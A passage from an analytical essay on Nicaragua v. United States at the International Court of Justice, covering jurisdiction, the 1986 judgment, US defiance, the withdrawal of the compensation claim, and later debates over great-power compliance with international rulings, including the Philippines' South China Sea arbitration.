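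Nicaragua's own declaration was the weaker part of its case. It had accepted the jurisdiction of the Court's forerunner in 1929, but apparently never completed the ratification needed to make its acceptance binding. In 1939 it sent a telegram saying that the ratification document would follow, but nobody could show that the document had arrived. The Statute of the present Court carries over older declarations that were still in force. The Court reasoned that Nicaragua's declaration was valid but not yet binding, and that it became binding when Nicaragua joined the new Statute in 1945. It added that the Court's yearbooks had listed Nicaragua as bound for decades without any objection from Nicaragua or anyone else.

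Five of the sixteen judges disagreed, and their objection had merit. The Court's authority depends on consent, and Nicaragua had perhaps never properly joined the system it was holding the United States to. However, the judges found by fourteen votes to two that a 1956 treaty of friendship, commerce and navigation between the two countries gave the Court a second basis for jurisdiction, though only over breaches of that treaty. Taking both grounds together, the Court voted fifteen to one to hear the case.

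American lawyers also argued that the dispute, if it belonged anywhere, belonged in the Security Council. Byrnes points out that the United States had a veto there. The Court replied that the Council has primary but not exclusive responsibility for peace, so both bodies could deal with the same conflict. If the judges had accepted the American argument, no permanent member could have faced a claim over its use of force.

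The Court had meanwhile issued provisional measures, which are interim orders that protect the parties' rights until judgment. On 10 May 1984 it unanimously told the United States to stop blocking access to Nicaraguan ports, in particular by laying mines. El Salvador asked to intervene to argue that the Court had no jurisdiction. According to the Court's overview of the case, *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua*, the judges ruled that request inadmissible at that stage. They held no hearing on it, although the United States claimed to be defending El Salvador.

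### The United States leaves

On 18 January 1985 the United States told the Court that the ruling on jurisdiction was "clearly and manifestly erroneous as to both fact and law", and that it would take no further part in the case. In a public statement the State Department called the suit a misuse of the Court for political purposes and complained that two of the judges came from Warsaw Pact countries. In May Reagan imposed a trade embargo on Nicaragua. On 7 October 1985 the United States ended its optional clause declaration, this time with the required six months' notice, but ending the declaration did not affect the pending case.

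The United States had been on the other side of this situation in 1980, when Iran refused to appear and the United States won a judgment against it over the seizure of the US embassy in Tehran.

Nicaragua still had to prove its case even though the United States was absent. In September 1985 it called five witnesses, including the former CIA analyst David MacMichael, and submitted a sworn statement from Chamorro. No American lawyer was there to cross-examine the witnesses, but the judges questioned them.

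The Court tried to compensate for the one-sided hearing in how it weighed the evidence, according to its *Summary of the Judgment of 27 June 1986* (1986). It used press reports only to corroborate other evidence. It gave most weight to officials' admissions that hurt their own side, and treated ministers' other statements "with great reserve". It also consulted a State Department booklet on Nicaragua's conduct that the United States had never formally submitted. These rules suited Nicaragua, because Reagan and other American officials had openly acknowledged supporting the contras.

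### The judgment of 27 June 1986

Fifteen judges decided the merits, including a French professor whom Nicaragua had chosen as judge ad hoc. They voted separately on sixteen points.

| Decision | Votes |
|---|---|
| The American treaty reservation applies | 11–4 |
| The United States was not acting in collective self-defence | 12–3 |
| It unlawfully intervened by arming, training and financing the contras | 12–3 |
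| It unlawfully used force, including by mining the harbours | 12–3 |
| It should have warned shipping about the mines | 14–1 |
| It must stop at once | 12–3 |
| It must make reparation for breaches of customary law | 12–3 |
| It must make reparation for breaches of the 1956 treaty | 14–1 |
| Both sides must seek a peaceful solution | 15–0 |

The Court held that the mining and several attacks on ports, oil installations and a naval base were unlawful uses of force. Arming and training the contras was also an unlawful use of force, but merely giving them money was not. The Court rejected the justification of collective self-defence, in which one state helps another to resist an attack. This requires an armed attack on the state that receives help, which must also declare itself attacked and ask for assistance, and the Court held that supplying weapons to rebels in another country is not an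 armed attack. On intervention, it held that a state may not coerce another over matters that each is free to decide for itself, such as its political system or foreign policy, and that supporting an armed movement to overthrow a government is coercion of this kind. The United States had to stop and to make reparation, in an amount that the Court would fix if the two countries could not agree.

The Court rejected some of Nicaragua's claims. Nicaragua had argued that the United States created the contras and directed their tactics. The Court found that the United States had largely financed, trained, equipped and organised their main force, but had not controlled it closely enough to be responsible for all its acts. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the contras committed murders and kidnappings to hold it responsible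 for those crimes. The Court also did not consider the loss of American aid and the reduced sugar quota unlawful intervention, though it found that the embargo breached the 1956 treaty.

The three judges who opposed the central findings came from the United States, Britain and Japan. Judges from France, Italy and Norway, all NATO countries, voted against the United States on each of those findings. Only one judge in the majority came from a Warsaw Pact state, so the American complaint about Warsaw Pact judges does not explain the result.

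### Custom in place of the Charter

Nicaragua relied on Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, which prohibits the use of force. The Court decided the case without ruling on breaches of the UN Charter or the charter of the Organization of American States, because an exception in the American declaration prevented it from doing so. The United States had excluded disputes "arising under a multilateral treaty" unless every party to the treaty that the decision would affect was also a party to the case. El Salvador was a party to the UN Charter but not to the case, and a ruling that the United States could not lawfully defend El Salvador would plainly affect it.

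The United States argued that this ended the matter, since the customary rules on force were the same as those in the Charter and the exception had removed them as well. The Court held that the exception removed only the treaties. A customary rule continues to exist after states write it into a treaty, even if the two have identical content. In any case, the customary rules on force differed from those in the Charter. For example, the Charter requires a state to report its acts of self-defence to the Security Council, but customary law does not.

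The Court then had to show that a customary ban on force existed. A customary rule requires a general practice among states and *opinio juris*, the belief among them that the law requires that practice. The Court inferred this belief partly from states' consent to General Assembly resolutions, above all the 1970 declaration on friendly relations between states, which the Assembly had adopted without a vote and with American support. It also noted that both parties agreed that the Charter's principles on force broadly matched custom.

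State practice was harder to establish, since states often use force. The Court answered that practice need not conform perfectly to a rule, and that a state which breaks a rule but defends its conduct by claiming an exception confirms that the rule exists. This reasoning helps weak states, because a great power that offers a legal excuse for an attack strengthens the prohibition that others can invoke against it.

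The judgment also gave Assembly resolutions more legal weight than their status as recommendations suggests. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, complained that a state could no longer distance itself from parts of a resolution it voted for without risking being accused of breaking the law. The objection has some merit, because governments often support resolutions as political gestures and might vote differently if they expected a court to treat their votes as statements about the law. In this case, though, the United States had accepted the ban on force both in the Charter and before the Court, so the Assembly's declaration was not the only evidence that it recognised the rule.

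### Schwebel's dissent

Stephen Schwebel, the American judge, wrote a dissent longer than the judgment, and its factual argument has held up better than the majority's treatment of the same evidence. Schwebel's dissenting opinion (1986) describes in detail Nicaraguan support for the rebels in El Salvador. Schwebel wrote that in 1981 the Reagan administration told Nicaragua it regarded the Sandinista revolution as irreversible and would coexist with it if the flow of arms stopped. The administration twice offered to resume aid on that condition. He also accused Nicaragua's representatives of "falsely" telling the Court that their government had never supplied arms.

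Under questioning from Judge Schwebel, Nicaragua's own witness, David MacMichael, conceded that arms had gone from Nicaragua to the Salvadoran rebels until early 1981. The majority accepted this, but said that the arms might well have crossed the country without the government's knowledge, and found too little evidence to hold Nicaragua responsible. Such ignorance is difficult to believe of a revolutionary government that openly sympathised with the rebels. In 1993 an explosion in a garage in Managua, the Nicaraguan capital, exposed a large arms cache belonging to Salvadoran guerrillas. Diplomats suspected that Sandinista officials had at least tolerated it. The cache does not show who sent weapons in 1980, but it made the majority's explanation look even more generous to Nicaragua.

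Schwebel argued that a state which arms, trains and shelters another country's rebels can be substantially involved in an armed attack, even if it sends no fighters itself. Otherwise, he feared, a predatory government could undermine a weaker neighbour while the neighbour's allies were barred from using force to help. The British judge, Sir Robert Jennings, shared this concern and thought it dangerous to define self-defence narrowly when the Security Council could not be relied on to protect anyone. El Salvador was a weak state too, and the rule that protected Nicaragua from the United States limited what an ally could do for El Salvador.

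Even if Schwebel was right about the facts, the American response was hard to justify. The Salvadoran rebels' main offensive had failed in January 1981, months before the United States began organising the contras. El Salvador did not tell the Court that it was the victim of an attack until August 1984, after the United States had mined Nicaragua's harbours. Mining commercial ports also seems an unlikely way to stop a country from sending rifles to guerrillas. Schwebel joined the majority in holding that the United States broke the law by failing to warn ships about the mines. If the United States had stayed in the case, it could have challenged Nicaragua's witnesses and produced its own intelligence.

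### Vetoes, a claim and its withdrawal

Nicaragua took the judgment to the Security Council, where eleven of the fifteen members voted on 31 July 1986 for a resolution calling for full and immediate compliance. Britain, France and Thailand abstained, and the United States vetoed the resolution. In October Nicaragua tried again, relying expressly on Article 94 of the Charter, the provision on enforcement. Security Council Report's *S/18428* records that the second draft made the same demand and that the United States vetoed it again. The vote was again eleven to one, with the same three abstentions.

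On 3 November 1986, the General Assembly voted 94 to 3, with 47 abstentions, to call for compliance with the judgment. Only El Salvador and Israel voted with the United States. The abstentions suggest that many American allies were unwilling to defend or condemn US conduct. The Assembly repeated its call in each of the next three years, with no visible effect.

American courts did not enforce the judgment either. Opponents of contra aid, including Americans living in Nicaragua, asked a federal court to stop the funding, arguing that it defied the judgment. They lost their appeal in 1988, according to Quimbee's summary of *Committee of U.S. Citizens Living in Nicaragua v. Reagan*. The judges held that private citizens could not enforce the Court's judgment, and that within the United States a later act of Congress overrides an earlier treaty obligation. Congress had approved the money, so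 the judges left the decision to Congress.

The question of compensation remained. In 1985 Nicaragua had asked for an immediate minimum award of $370.2 million for direct damage, excluding deaths. Its full claim, the *Memorial of Nicaragua*, filed on 29 March 1988, covered deaths and injuries, destroyed property, the cost of defence, losses from the embargo, lost economic development, violations of sovereignty and moral damage. Nicaragua based the claim on a principle from 1928, that reparation must as far as possible "wipe out all the consequences" of an unlawful act, and pointed out that the United States had relied on the same principle in its case against Iran. According to a 1991 report in the American Christian magazine Sojourners, Nicaragua put the total at $17 billion, several times the country's annual output.

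In February 1990 the Sandinistas lost an election to Violeta Chamorro, whom the United States supported. Before leaving office, they passed a law requiring future governments to pursue the claim. The new legislature repealed the law in 1991. Sojourners reported that the American government had pressed Chamorro to drop the case since she took office in April 1990. On 12 September 1991 Nicaragua told the Court that it renounced all further right of action, and on 26 September the Court removed the case from its list.

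Within a day of the announcement, the International Monetary Fund approved a $55 million loan, and the World Bank said it would lend $110 million. The United States cancelled $259.5 million of Nicaraguan debt, about 88 per cent of what Nicaragua owed it. Sojourners presented the debt relief as a reward for dropping the case, and the timing makes a connection likely. But the United States wanted Chamorro's government to succeed and might have cancelled much of the debt anyway. If the relief was a settlement, Nicaragua got about 70 per cent of the minimum it had demanded in 1985, or 1.5 per cent of its later claim.

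### Did the case help end military aid to the contras?

American military aid to the contras ended in 1988. Paul Reichler, a Washington lawyer who helped plan and argue Nicaragua's case, has maintained that the litigation helped end it. The United States would never obey the Court just because a judge told it to, but Congress paid for the war and had to vote on it repeatedly. On his account, the case put sworn evidence of American conduct on the public record, and the Court, which the United States had helped to found, then declared that conduct illegal. This embarrassed members of Congress who valued the country's reputation for respecting law. Because the votes were close, the case did not have to persuade many of them.

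Nicaragua chose lawyers and witnesses who fitted this strategy. Alongside Reichler, it hired Abram Chayes, a Harvard professor who had been the State Department's chief lawyer under President Kennedy. Its witnesses included a former CIA analyst and an American law professor, whom Americans would find harder to dismiss than a Sandinista minister.

The argument can be tested against the dates of the votes.

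| Date | Vote in Congress | Stage of the case |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July 1983 | House votes 228–195 to end covert aid; the Senate does not agree | Just over eight months before Nicaragua sues |
| 10 April 1984 | Senate votes 84–12 against funding the mining, in a non-binding resolution | The day after filing |
| 24 May 1984 | House votes 241–177 against contra aid | Two weeks after the interim order |
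| October 1984 | Congress bans military aid | Before the ruling on jurisdiction |
| 12 June 1985 | House votes 248–184 for $27 million in non-military aid | After the United States leaves the case |
| 20 March 1986 | House rejects $100 million in aid, mostly military, 222–210 | Judgment pending |
| 27 March 1986 | Senate approves the $100 million, 53–47 | Judgment pending |
| 25 June 1986 | House approves the $100 million, 221–209 | Two days before the judgment |
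| 13 August 1986 | Senate approves it again, 53–47 | Seven weeks after the judgment |
| 3 February 1988 | House rejects further military aid, 219–211 | Nineteen months after the judgment |

The case is more likely to have influenced the 1984 ban on contra aid. Opposition in Congress had grown that spring, and the interim order of 10 May gave critics something to cite. But the House had already voted to end the aid in 1983, and the senators who voted on 10 April were reacting to press reports about the mines. US Foreign Policy Perspective's *Nicaragua 1982-88* offers the simpler explanation that Congress restricted the aid out of institutional pride and fear of being drawn into a guerrilla war. The administration had told Congress that it only wanted to stop arms reaching El Salvador, and then newspapers reported that the contras meant to take Managua.

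The votes of 1986 are stronger evidence against Reichler's account. The House moved towards supporting the contras after the witnesses' evidence had been public for nine months. In comparable votes before and after the judgment, the Senate split 53 to 47 both times. Envío, a journal published by the Central American University in Managua, described the approval of the $100 million as a sort of "official declaration" of war. Many Americans may not have known about the judgment. The Intercept (2024) recalls that the public "barely noticed" it.

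Several other things had changed by early 1988. In the November 1986 elections, the Democrats won control of the Senate and gained a few seats in the House. The Iran-Contra scandal broke the same month, revealing that officials had secretly sold weapons to Iran and diverted some of the proceeds to the contras while Congress's ban was in force. In March 1987 the House voted 230 to 196 to withhold the last part of the $100 million until the administration accounted for the missing money, but the Senate did not agree.

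On 7 August 1987, the presidents of the five Central American countries signed a peace plan proposed by Óscar Arias of Costa Rica. It called for ceasefires, democratic reforms and an end to outside aid for rebel forces. Arias won the Nobel Peace Prize two months later. Members of Congress who disliked the Sandinistas could now vote against military aid in order to give the plan a chance, without appearing to abandon the region. The House rejected the aid in February 1988, and the Sandinistas and the contras agreed a ceasefire in March. A week later Congress approved food, clothing and medical supplies for the contras by large majorities.

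In February 1988, a House member from Virginia wrote to Reagan that Congress and the country had been divided over Nicaragua "for the past six years" (Reagan Library, 1988). By that count, the division began two years before the case. The House shifted by only about ten votes between June 1986 and February 1988, so it is impossible to rule out that the judgment changed a few minds. But the scandal and the peace plan happened closer to the decisive vote, and both gave wavering members a direct reason to change sides.

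The case may have had some influence through the peace plan. In July 1986 Nicaragua also sued Costa Rica and Honduras for letting the contras use their territory. It dropped the suit against Costa Rica within days of signing the plan and later withdrew the one against Honduras. The lawsuits therefore gave Nicaragua something to offer its neighbours, but it is less clear that they made the neighbours more willing to sign, since both had their own reasons to want the war to end.

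### Nicaragua's returns

Set against the six possible gains from international law, the results were uneven.

| Possible gain | What Nicaragua got |
|---|---|
| Changed conduct | Little. The mining stopped, but the contra programme and the embargo continued after the judgment. |
| Compensation | None through the Court. |
| Political cost to the United States | Some abroad. Any effect on Congress is unproven and was probably small. |
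| A new or clarified rule | A great deal. |
| Bargaining power | Probably some, in the debt negotiations of 1991 and perhaps in the regional peace talks. |
| A place on the agenda | Yes: two votes in the Security Council on compliance and four Assembly resolutions. |

The Court had little to do with the end of the mining, since American officials had said in April 1984, before the interim order, that it was already over. The embargo lasted until Chamorro won the election. By then Nicaraguans had lived through almost a decade of war, and many voters had reason to expect that peace with the United States required a change of government. A realist can fairly say that the United States got the government it wanted despite losing the case.

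The legal gains have lasted longer. The legal scholar William Schabas suggests in *Nicaragua and the Use of Force* that the judgment "may well have" crowned the long development of the ban on aggression. In 2003, in a case brought by Iran, the Court applied the 1986 definition of an armed attack to the United States itself and rejected its claim that destroying Iranian oil platforms in 1987 and 1988 was self-defence. Iran still got no compensation, because the Court found no breach of the commercial treaty that gave it jurisdiction. In 2005 the Court relied on the rule against supporting another country's rebels when it ruled for the Democratic Republic of the Congo against Uganda, which led to the compensation award of 2022.

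The effective control test has been less helpful to victims. In 2007 the Court applied it in Bosnia's case against Serbia and held that Serbia was not responsible for the genocide Bosnian Serb forces committed at Srebrenica, though Serbia had failed in its duty to prevent the genocide. A powerful state can still finance and equip a foreign armed group without being responsible for the group's crimes, as long as it does not direct the operations in which they are committed.

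Sandinista supporters marked the judgment's fortieth anniversary in 2026 but drew different lessons from it. Canizalez (2026), in *Hoy se cumple 40 años de la Victoria Jurídica de Nicaragua*, reported for a pro-government radio station that the country was celebrating a legal victory. A European solidarity committee was more sceptical in Tercera Información's *Nicaragua contra Estados Unidos* (2026). It valued the case for showing that even the greatest power could be brought before a court and found responsible, but stressed that the United States never complied or paid, and continued to fund the contras until the peace accords. The committee compared the case with the American seizure of Venezuela's president in January 2026, and asked what legal defence a country has against such an operation.

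Under the 1986 judgment, an attacker that pleads self-defence must show that an armed attack took place. This rule applies to that case, but the judgment does not give Venezuela a court in which it could compel the United States to answer. *What Can Be Expected of International Law* (Kenny, 2026) treats the operation as one of several signs that the American government's attitude is putting unprecedented strain on the international legal order.

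Nicaragua has never fully accepted that the case is closed. Daniel Ortega, who led the country during the war and returned to power in 2007, proposed a referendum in 2011 on whether to revive the claim for damages. That year Nicaragua also told the General Assembly that it reserved the right to compensation, a position that is hard to sustain in law because it formally renounced the claim in 1991. Nicaragua has since become one of the Court's most frequent litigants. In September 2026 it argued in The Hague that Germany was complicit in what it described as genocide in Gaza, according to AFP's *Nicaragua accuses Germany of multiple violations of law in Gaza genocide case* (2026).

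## Compliance by great powers and enforcement by other states

The American refusal to carry out the Nicaragua judgment was unusual. Most states that lose at the International Court of Justice eventually do most of what the judgment requires. According to Webb's *Patience and Perseverance*, Abdulqawi Yusuf, then the Court's president, said in 2018 that compliance was "nearly total". Joan Donoghue, the American judge, estimated in 2014 that states complied with perhaps three quarters of judgments. Neither estimate separates great powers from other defendants.

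### How often states comply

Compliance here means conduct that matches what a judgment or order requires, whatever the motive. Sir Robert Jennings, a former president of the Court, complained that the Court publishes every detail of a case up to the judgment, but it is hard to find out what happened afterwards. Scholars have to piece the record together from press reports, letters to the UN and government statements.

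Constanze Schulte's 2004 book covers both judgments and provisional measures, or interim orders. *Compliance With Final Judgments of the International Court of Justice Since 1987* (Paulson, 2004) examines whether the parties to fourteen judgments accepted each one as final and made a reasonable, good-faith effort to carry it out. *Jurisdiction and Compliance in Recent Decisions of the International Court of Justice* (Llamzon, 2007) covers judgments after the Nicaragua case in which the winner complained of non-compliance. Webb reviews the final judgments of the decade to 2023, and Matei Alexianu follows provisional measures up to the same year. *The World Court's Enforcement Dilemma* (Garay, Hathaway and Zhang, 2025) draws on most of this work and concludes that compliance is declining.

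| Study | Decisions covered | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Schulte (2004) | Judgments and provisional measures since 1946 | Open defiance of four judgments; a poor record on provisional measures |
| Paulson (2004) | Final judgments, 1987–2004, compared with 1946–1987 | Full compliance with about 60 per cent, down from about 80 per cent |
| Llamzon (2007) | Disputed judgments after Nicaragua | Substantial but imperfect compliance with almost all |
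| Webb | Twenty final judgments, 2013–2023 | Full compliance with five, partial with four, none with four; five required no action |
| Alexianu (2023) | Provisional measures | Compliance with about 50 per cent, and falling |

The drop from 80 to 60 per cent is uncertain, because with fourteen judgments a single case moves the rate by seven points, and recent judgments have had less time to take effect. A 1987 study came too early to establish whether states would carry out three judgments from the previous two years, and Paulson later found that they apparently had. Paulson rated El Salvador's compliance lower because it had not finished demarcating the border with Honduras that the Court drew in 1992. The two countries finished in 2006, two years after Paulson's article.

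Other choices probably make compliance look better than it is. Where information was scarce and nobody had complained publicly, Paulson assumed that the loser had complied. But a weak state that wins may keep quiet because, for example, it needs a loan from the loser. Webb counts Uganda as fully compliant because it had paid the first of five annual instalments to the Democratic Republic of the Congo. She also counts Greece as having obeyed a 2011 judgment that it had wrongly opposed Macedonia's entry into NATO, because Greece ratified Macedonia's membership in 2019. By then Macedonia had agreed to call itself North Macedonia, the kind of concession Greece had been holding out for.

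Provisional measures have a worse record. The Court often orders a state to stop at once in the middle of a conflict, before deciding who is right. In 1999 the United States executed Walter LaGrand, a German citizen, despite the Court's order to take all measures at its disposal to prevent the execution. Two years later the Court confirmed that such orders are binding. *Provisional Measures at the Crossroads* puts compliance since then at about half. Garay and colleagues name Myanmar, Russia and Israel among the states that have largely ignored recent orders.

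It can even be unclear whether an order still applies. Völkerrechtsblog's *When Does the Obligation to Comply with Provisional Measures End* argues that the March 2022 order for Russia to suspend military operations in Ukraine probably lapsed in February 2024, when the Court held that it could not judge the invasion. Russia had ignored the order for almost two years by then.

These figures are very weak evidence about great powers, because only two of the seventeen recent judgments that Webb names had a permanent member of the Security Council as defendant. France defeated Equatorial Guinea's claim, so it had nothing to carry out. The Court ordered the United States to compensate Iran over Iranian assets, and Webb found no report by October 2023 that the two had begun to negotiate the amount. Great powers have sometimes obeyed the Court. In 1953 it ruled that Britain had to arbitrate a Greek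 shipowner's claim, and Britain did so and won the arbitration.

In *Weapon of the Weak*, Goldenziel, Blochberger and Granholm (2025) assembled a dataset of all cases at the Court, the Permanent Court of Arbitration, the law of the sea tribunal and the World Trade Organization, and argue that weaker states increasingly use the Court to challenge stronger ones. Garay and colleagues cite this work as evidence that weaker states are also slightly more likely to win relief. This may be because litigation is expensive for weaker states, so they bring only their best claims. A ruling in their favour may still go unenforced, and the stronger party in a case may not be a great power.

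### The disputes that never reach a court

Compliance rates describe only the disputes that courts have decided. An invented example shows how misleading this can be.

Suppose a great power has 100 disputes with weaker states, 40 over minor matters and 60 over matters it cares about deeply. It would obey 90 per cent of adverse rulings in the minor disputes and 10 per cent in the important ones. If a court ruled against it in all 100, it would obey 42 times. But it accepts jurisdiction only over the minor disputes. The court therefore rules against it in those 40 cases, it obeys 36 of the rulings, and scholars report a compliance rate of 90 per cent.

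Now suppose that weak states find an old treaty clause that lets them sue over ten of the important disputes. The great power obeys one of the ten rulings. Its compliance rate drops to 74 per cent, even though its attitude to the law has not changed and the weak states have gained one act of compliance.

Something similar may explain part of the recent decline. Applicants have used the Genocide Convention to bring wars and mass atrocities before the Court, where defendants have much more at stake than in a dispute over fishing limits. Garay and colleagues accept that losing states are more likely to reject decisions in such cases. Conversely, Llamzon suggests that compliance improved after Nicaragua partly because the Court became more cautious about accepting jurisdiction. The Court later dismissed the Marshall Islands' cases against nuclear powers, so those states had no judgment to defy.

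Shigeru Oda, a Japanese judge who served on the Court for 27 years, thought that states would obey when both had agreed to submit a particular dispute, and resist when one had sued the other on the basis of consent given years earlier. Llamzon tested this and found that how a case reached the Court was a poor predictor of compliance. The finding is encouraging for weak states, which depend on consent given in advance. Of 105 cases filed by December 2004, 75 relied on such consent and only 19 on a special agreement to submit the dispute. But these numbers exclude states that have withdrawn their consent altogether.

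Applicants are also selective. The political scientists Davis and Morse found that states are more likely to bring cases against important trading partners. Countries that trade heavily have good reasons to settle a dispute whatever a court decides, so not all of their compliance can be credited to the Court.

### Why a state might obey

In *The Limits of International Law* (2005), the American law professors Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner argue that states follow international law when it serves their interests or when a stronger state coerces them. On this view, courts are useful mainly to states that already want a settlement and need someone to specify the terms, and a great power obeys a judgment only when it believes it will lose little by doing so.

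Posner has also argued that the Court is in decline. According to figures that Llamzon reproduces, 60 per cent of states accepted its compulsory jurisdiction in 1950, but only 34 per cent did by the mid-2000s. Between 1946 and 1965, states concluded almost ten treaties a year with clauses referring disputes to the Court, compared with little more than one a year between 1986 and 2004. The decline in these treaties is more worrying than the fall in the share of states accepting compulsory jurisdiction, which owes much to decolonisation. The UN had only 60 members in 1950, so the number of accepting states rose from 36 to about 65 even as their share fell. The Court's caseload has also grown, from one or two cases at a time in the 1970s to between twenty and thirty now.

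Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, made the realist case in July 2016, writing that no permanent member of the Security Council had ever accepted an international court's ruling that, in its own view, infringed its sovereignty or national security. There are few clear counterexamples. But the words "in its own view" make the claim hard to disprove, because whenever a great power obeys a ruling, a realist can conclude that it did not consider the matter vital. A fair test needs a case whose importance was obvious before the ruling.

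Defenders of courts reply that even when the losing government rejects a ruling, the ruling can change what other states, companies and domestic institutions do, and so make defiance harder. When the Kremlin rejected the Court's order of March 2022, a spokesperson for Ukraine's foreign ministry predicted that Russia would one day want to rejoin the "family of civilised nations" and would have to comply first. Albania's case offers some support for the idea that compliance can come late. It refused for four decades to pay Britain the damages the Court awarded in 1949 for mines that had struck British warships, and settled in 1992, after communist rule had collapsed and it needed Western help.

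Companies respond to rulings because they need secure title before they invest. In 2000 Surinamese gunboats expelled an oil rig from waters that both Suriname and Guyana claimed. An arbitral tribunal drew the boundary in 2007, and the company that had hired the rig later returned to drill on Guyana's side. Both governments had accepted the award, however, so the company did not have to worry about being expelled again.

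A great power's domestic institutions can respond differently to the same judgment. In 2004 the International Court of Justice held that the United States had failed to tell Mexican prisoners on death row of their right to contact their consulate, and ordered it to review their convictions and sentences. Oklahoma's governor commuted one prisoner's death sentence within weeks, citing the judgment among other reasons. President George W. Bush told state courts to give effect to the ruling. But the Supreme Court held in 2008 that neither the judgment nor the president's instruction bound state courts, and Texas executed José Medellín, one of the prisoners, that August.

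Courts elsewhere have obstructed rulings too. In 2014, Italy's constitutional court refused to apply the Court's judgment protecting Germany from lawsuits over Nazi crimes, because doing so would have left the victims without a remedy. Marchuk writes that Russia's constitutional court has raised sovereignty to *jus cogens*, the class of rules that allow no exceptions. A court with that view is unlikely to help a foreign applicant against its own government.

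### The Philippines against China

The Philippines' arbitration against China meets the condition that Allison's claim lacks, because China clearly regarded the South China Sea as vital before the case began. In 2012, after a standoff between the two countries' ships, China took control of Scarborough Shoal, a reef about 200 kilometres from the Philippine coast. The Philippines began proceedings in January 2013 under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which gives each coastal state control of fishing and seabed resources in an exclusive economic zone extending up to 200 nautical miles from its shore.

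States that join the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea accept compulsory settlement of most disputes about it, and may opt out only for a few listed subjects. If two states have not chosen the same court, either can take the other to arbitration. China joined in 1996, and in 2006 it excluded disputes over sea boundaries, historic title, military activities and some law enforcement from compulsory settlement. The Convention does not cover sovereignty over land, including islands.

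The Philippines' lawyers therefore asked what maritime zones the reefs could generate, whether China had any historic rights to the surrounding resources, and whether its conduct was lawful. They left out who owned the reefs and where the boundary ran. Their leader, Paul Reichler, had helped Nicaragua sue the United States.

China refused to take part in the arbitration and appointed no arbitrator. The president of the law of the sea tribunal, a Japanese judge, therefore appointed four of the five arbitrators, and China cited this as a sign of bias. In December 2014 China published a paper arguing that the case was really about sovereignty and boundaries. The arbitrators treated the paper as an objection to their jurisdiction and held a separate hearing on that objection.

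China had a reasonable point that if no reef in the area has an economic zone of its own, China has nothing there that could overlap with the Philippine zone, and there is hardly a boundary left to negotiate. The arbitrators answered that whether two zones exist is a separate question from where to divide them. That is logically sound, but a state that had opted out of boundary cases could understandably feel outmanoeuvred.

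On 12 July 2016 the arbitrators ruled unanimously for the Philippines on nearly every point. The award was final and legally binding on China, which called it "null and void". China's conduct since then offers little support for the view that great powers obey such rulings.

| What the arbitrators found | What China has done since |
|---|---|
| China has no historic rights to resources beyond what the Convention allows. | It maintains its claim to most of the sea, and published a new map of it in 2023. |
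| Mischief Reef lies in the Philippine zone, and China had no right to build there. | It keeps a military base with an airstrip on the reef. |
| China unlawfully stopped Filipinos from fishing at Scarborough Shoal. | It let them return in late 2016, but later restricted access again. It announced a nature reserve there in September 2025. |
| China unlawfully interfered with Philippine oil exploration at Reed Bank. | Its pressure has kept Philippine companies from drilling there. |
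| Chinese ships endangered Philippine vessels. | Ramming and the use of water cannon have continued. |

The fishermen returned in 2016 after a visit to Beijing by Rodrigo Duterte, the new Philippine president, who had set the award aside in the hope of Chinese investment. Their access depended on China's goodwill, although their return looks like partial compliance. In September 2023 the Philippine coast guard found a 300-metre floating barrier near the shoal and cut it. In August 2025 a Chinese destroyer collided with a Chinese coast guard ship while both were chasing a Philippine vessel nearby.

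China has not built a base on Scarborough Shoal. The award may have contributed to this restraint, but so may American warnings in early 2016 and the risk of a clash with a US ally. The award had little to do with the temporary arrangement of July 2024 that let the Philippines supply its soldiers on a grounded ship at Second Thomas Shoal. The arbitrators had declined to rule on the standoff there because it involved military activities. The two governments negotiated the arrangement after a violent encounter in which a Filipino sailor lost a thumb.

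Third states have been more supportive of the award, though their initial response was weak. In July 2016 the European Union merely acknowledged it, because some members did not want to offend China. Cambodia kept it out of a joint statement by the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). But in 2020 Indonesia cited the award in a letter to the UN rejecting China's claims, and Britain, France and Germany relied on it in a joint letter. The United States formally aligned its position with the award the same year, although it has never joined the Convention. India called for adherence to it in 2023. More than twenty governments, including Australia, Canada, Japan and New Zealand, have now publicly urged China and the Philippines to respect it.

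Many of the states that backed the 2016 South China Sea award are American allies and would probably have opposed China anyway. Indonesia's support is better evidence of the award's influence, because Indonesia is not an American ally, trades heavily with China and usually avoids taking sides. The award gave it a legal argument for protecting its own waters that did not require endorsing American policy. Some supporters do not apply the award's reasoning to their own claims. The arbitrators found that even Itu Aba, the largest natural island in the Spratly group, could not generate an exclusive economic zone, but the United States, France and Japan all claim such zones around tiny islands of their own.

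The award did little to reassure companies. In 2017 and 2018 Vietnam told the Spanish oil company Repsol to stop work in areas off the Vietnamese coast, reportedly after Chinese threats. Vietnam's legal claim to those areas was stronger after the arbitrators rejected the historic rights on which China relied, but Repsol still could not drill unless Vietnam was willing to confront Chinese ships.

The award's value also depends on the Philippine government's willingness to use it. Duterte told the UN General Assembly in 2020 that the award was now part of international law and beyond compromise, but dismissed it as a piece of paper the following year. His successor, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., has invoked it regularly since 2022. In 2026, ten years after the award, the Philippines chairs ASEAN and has made a code of conduct with China for the South China Sea one of its main aims. The award gives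 it a firm legal position in those talks but does not secure the agreement of the other ASEAN members, several of which would rather not mention the subject.

### A right for every state to enforce

Third states may be the most promising source of pressure, and the law might allow them to do more than protest in writing. Under the usual rule, a state injured by another's unlawful act may respond with countermeasures. These are normally unlawful acts, such as suspending an air traffic treaty, that the law permits in order to make the other state return to its obligations. They must be proportionate and as far as possible reversible, and they may never involve force. Acts that are unfriendly but lawful, such as cancelling aid a state had no duty to give, need no such justification.

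Garay and colleagues argue that the right to take countermeasures should extend to every state whenever a party defies the International Court of Justice.

1. The ban on aggressive force is a duty that each state owes to all others, as the Court said in 1970.
2. States used to settle disputes by war. A ban on war therefore requires a peaceful way of settling them with authority.
3. The Court has that role. It is the only international court with general jurisdiction, and every UN member is a party to its Statute.
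4. A state that disobeys the Court weakens it, whatever the case was about, and so damages an institution that protects everyone from war.
5. The duty to comply is therefore owed to all states, although only the parties to the case have to carry it out.
6. When a state breaches a duty owed to all, any state may take countermeasures.

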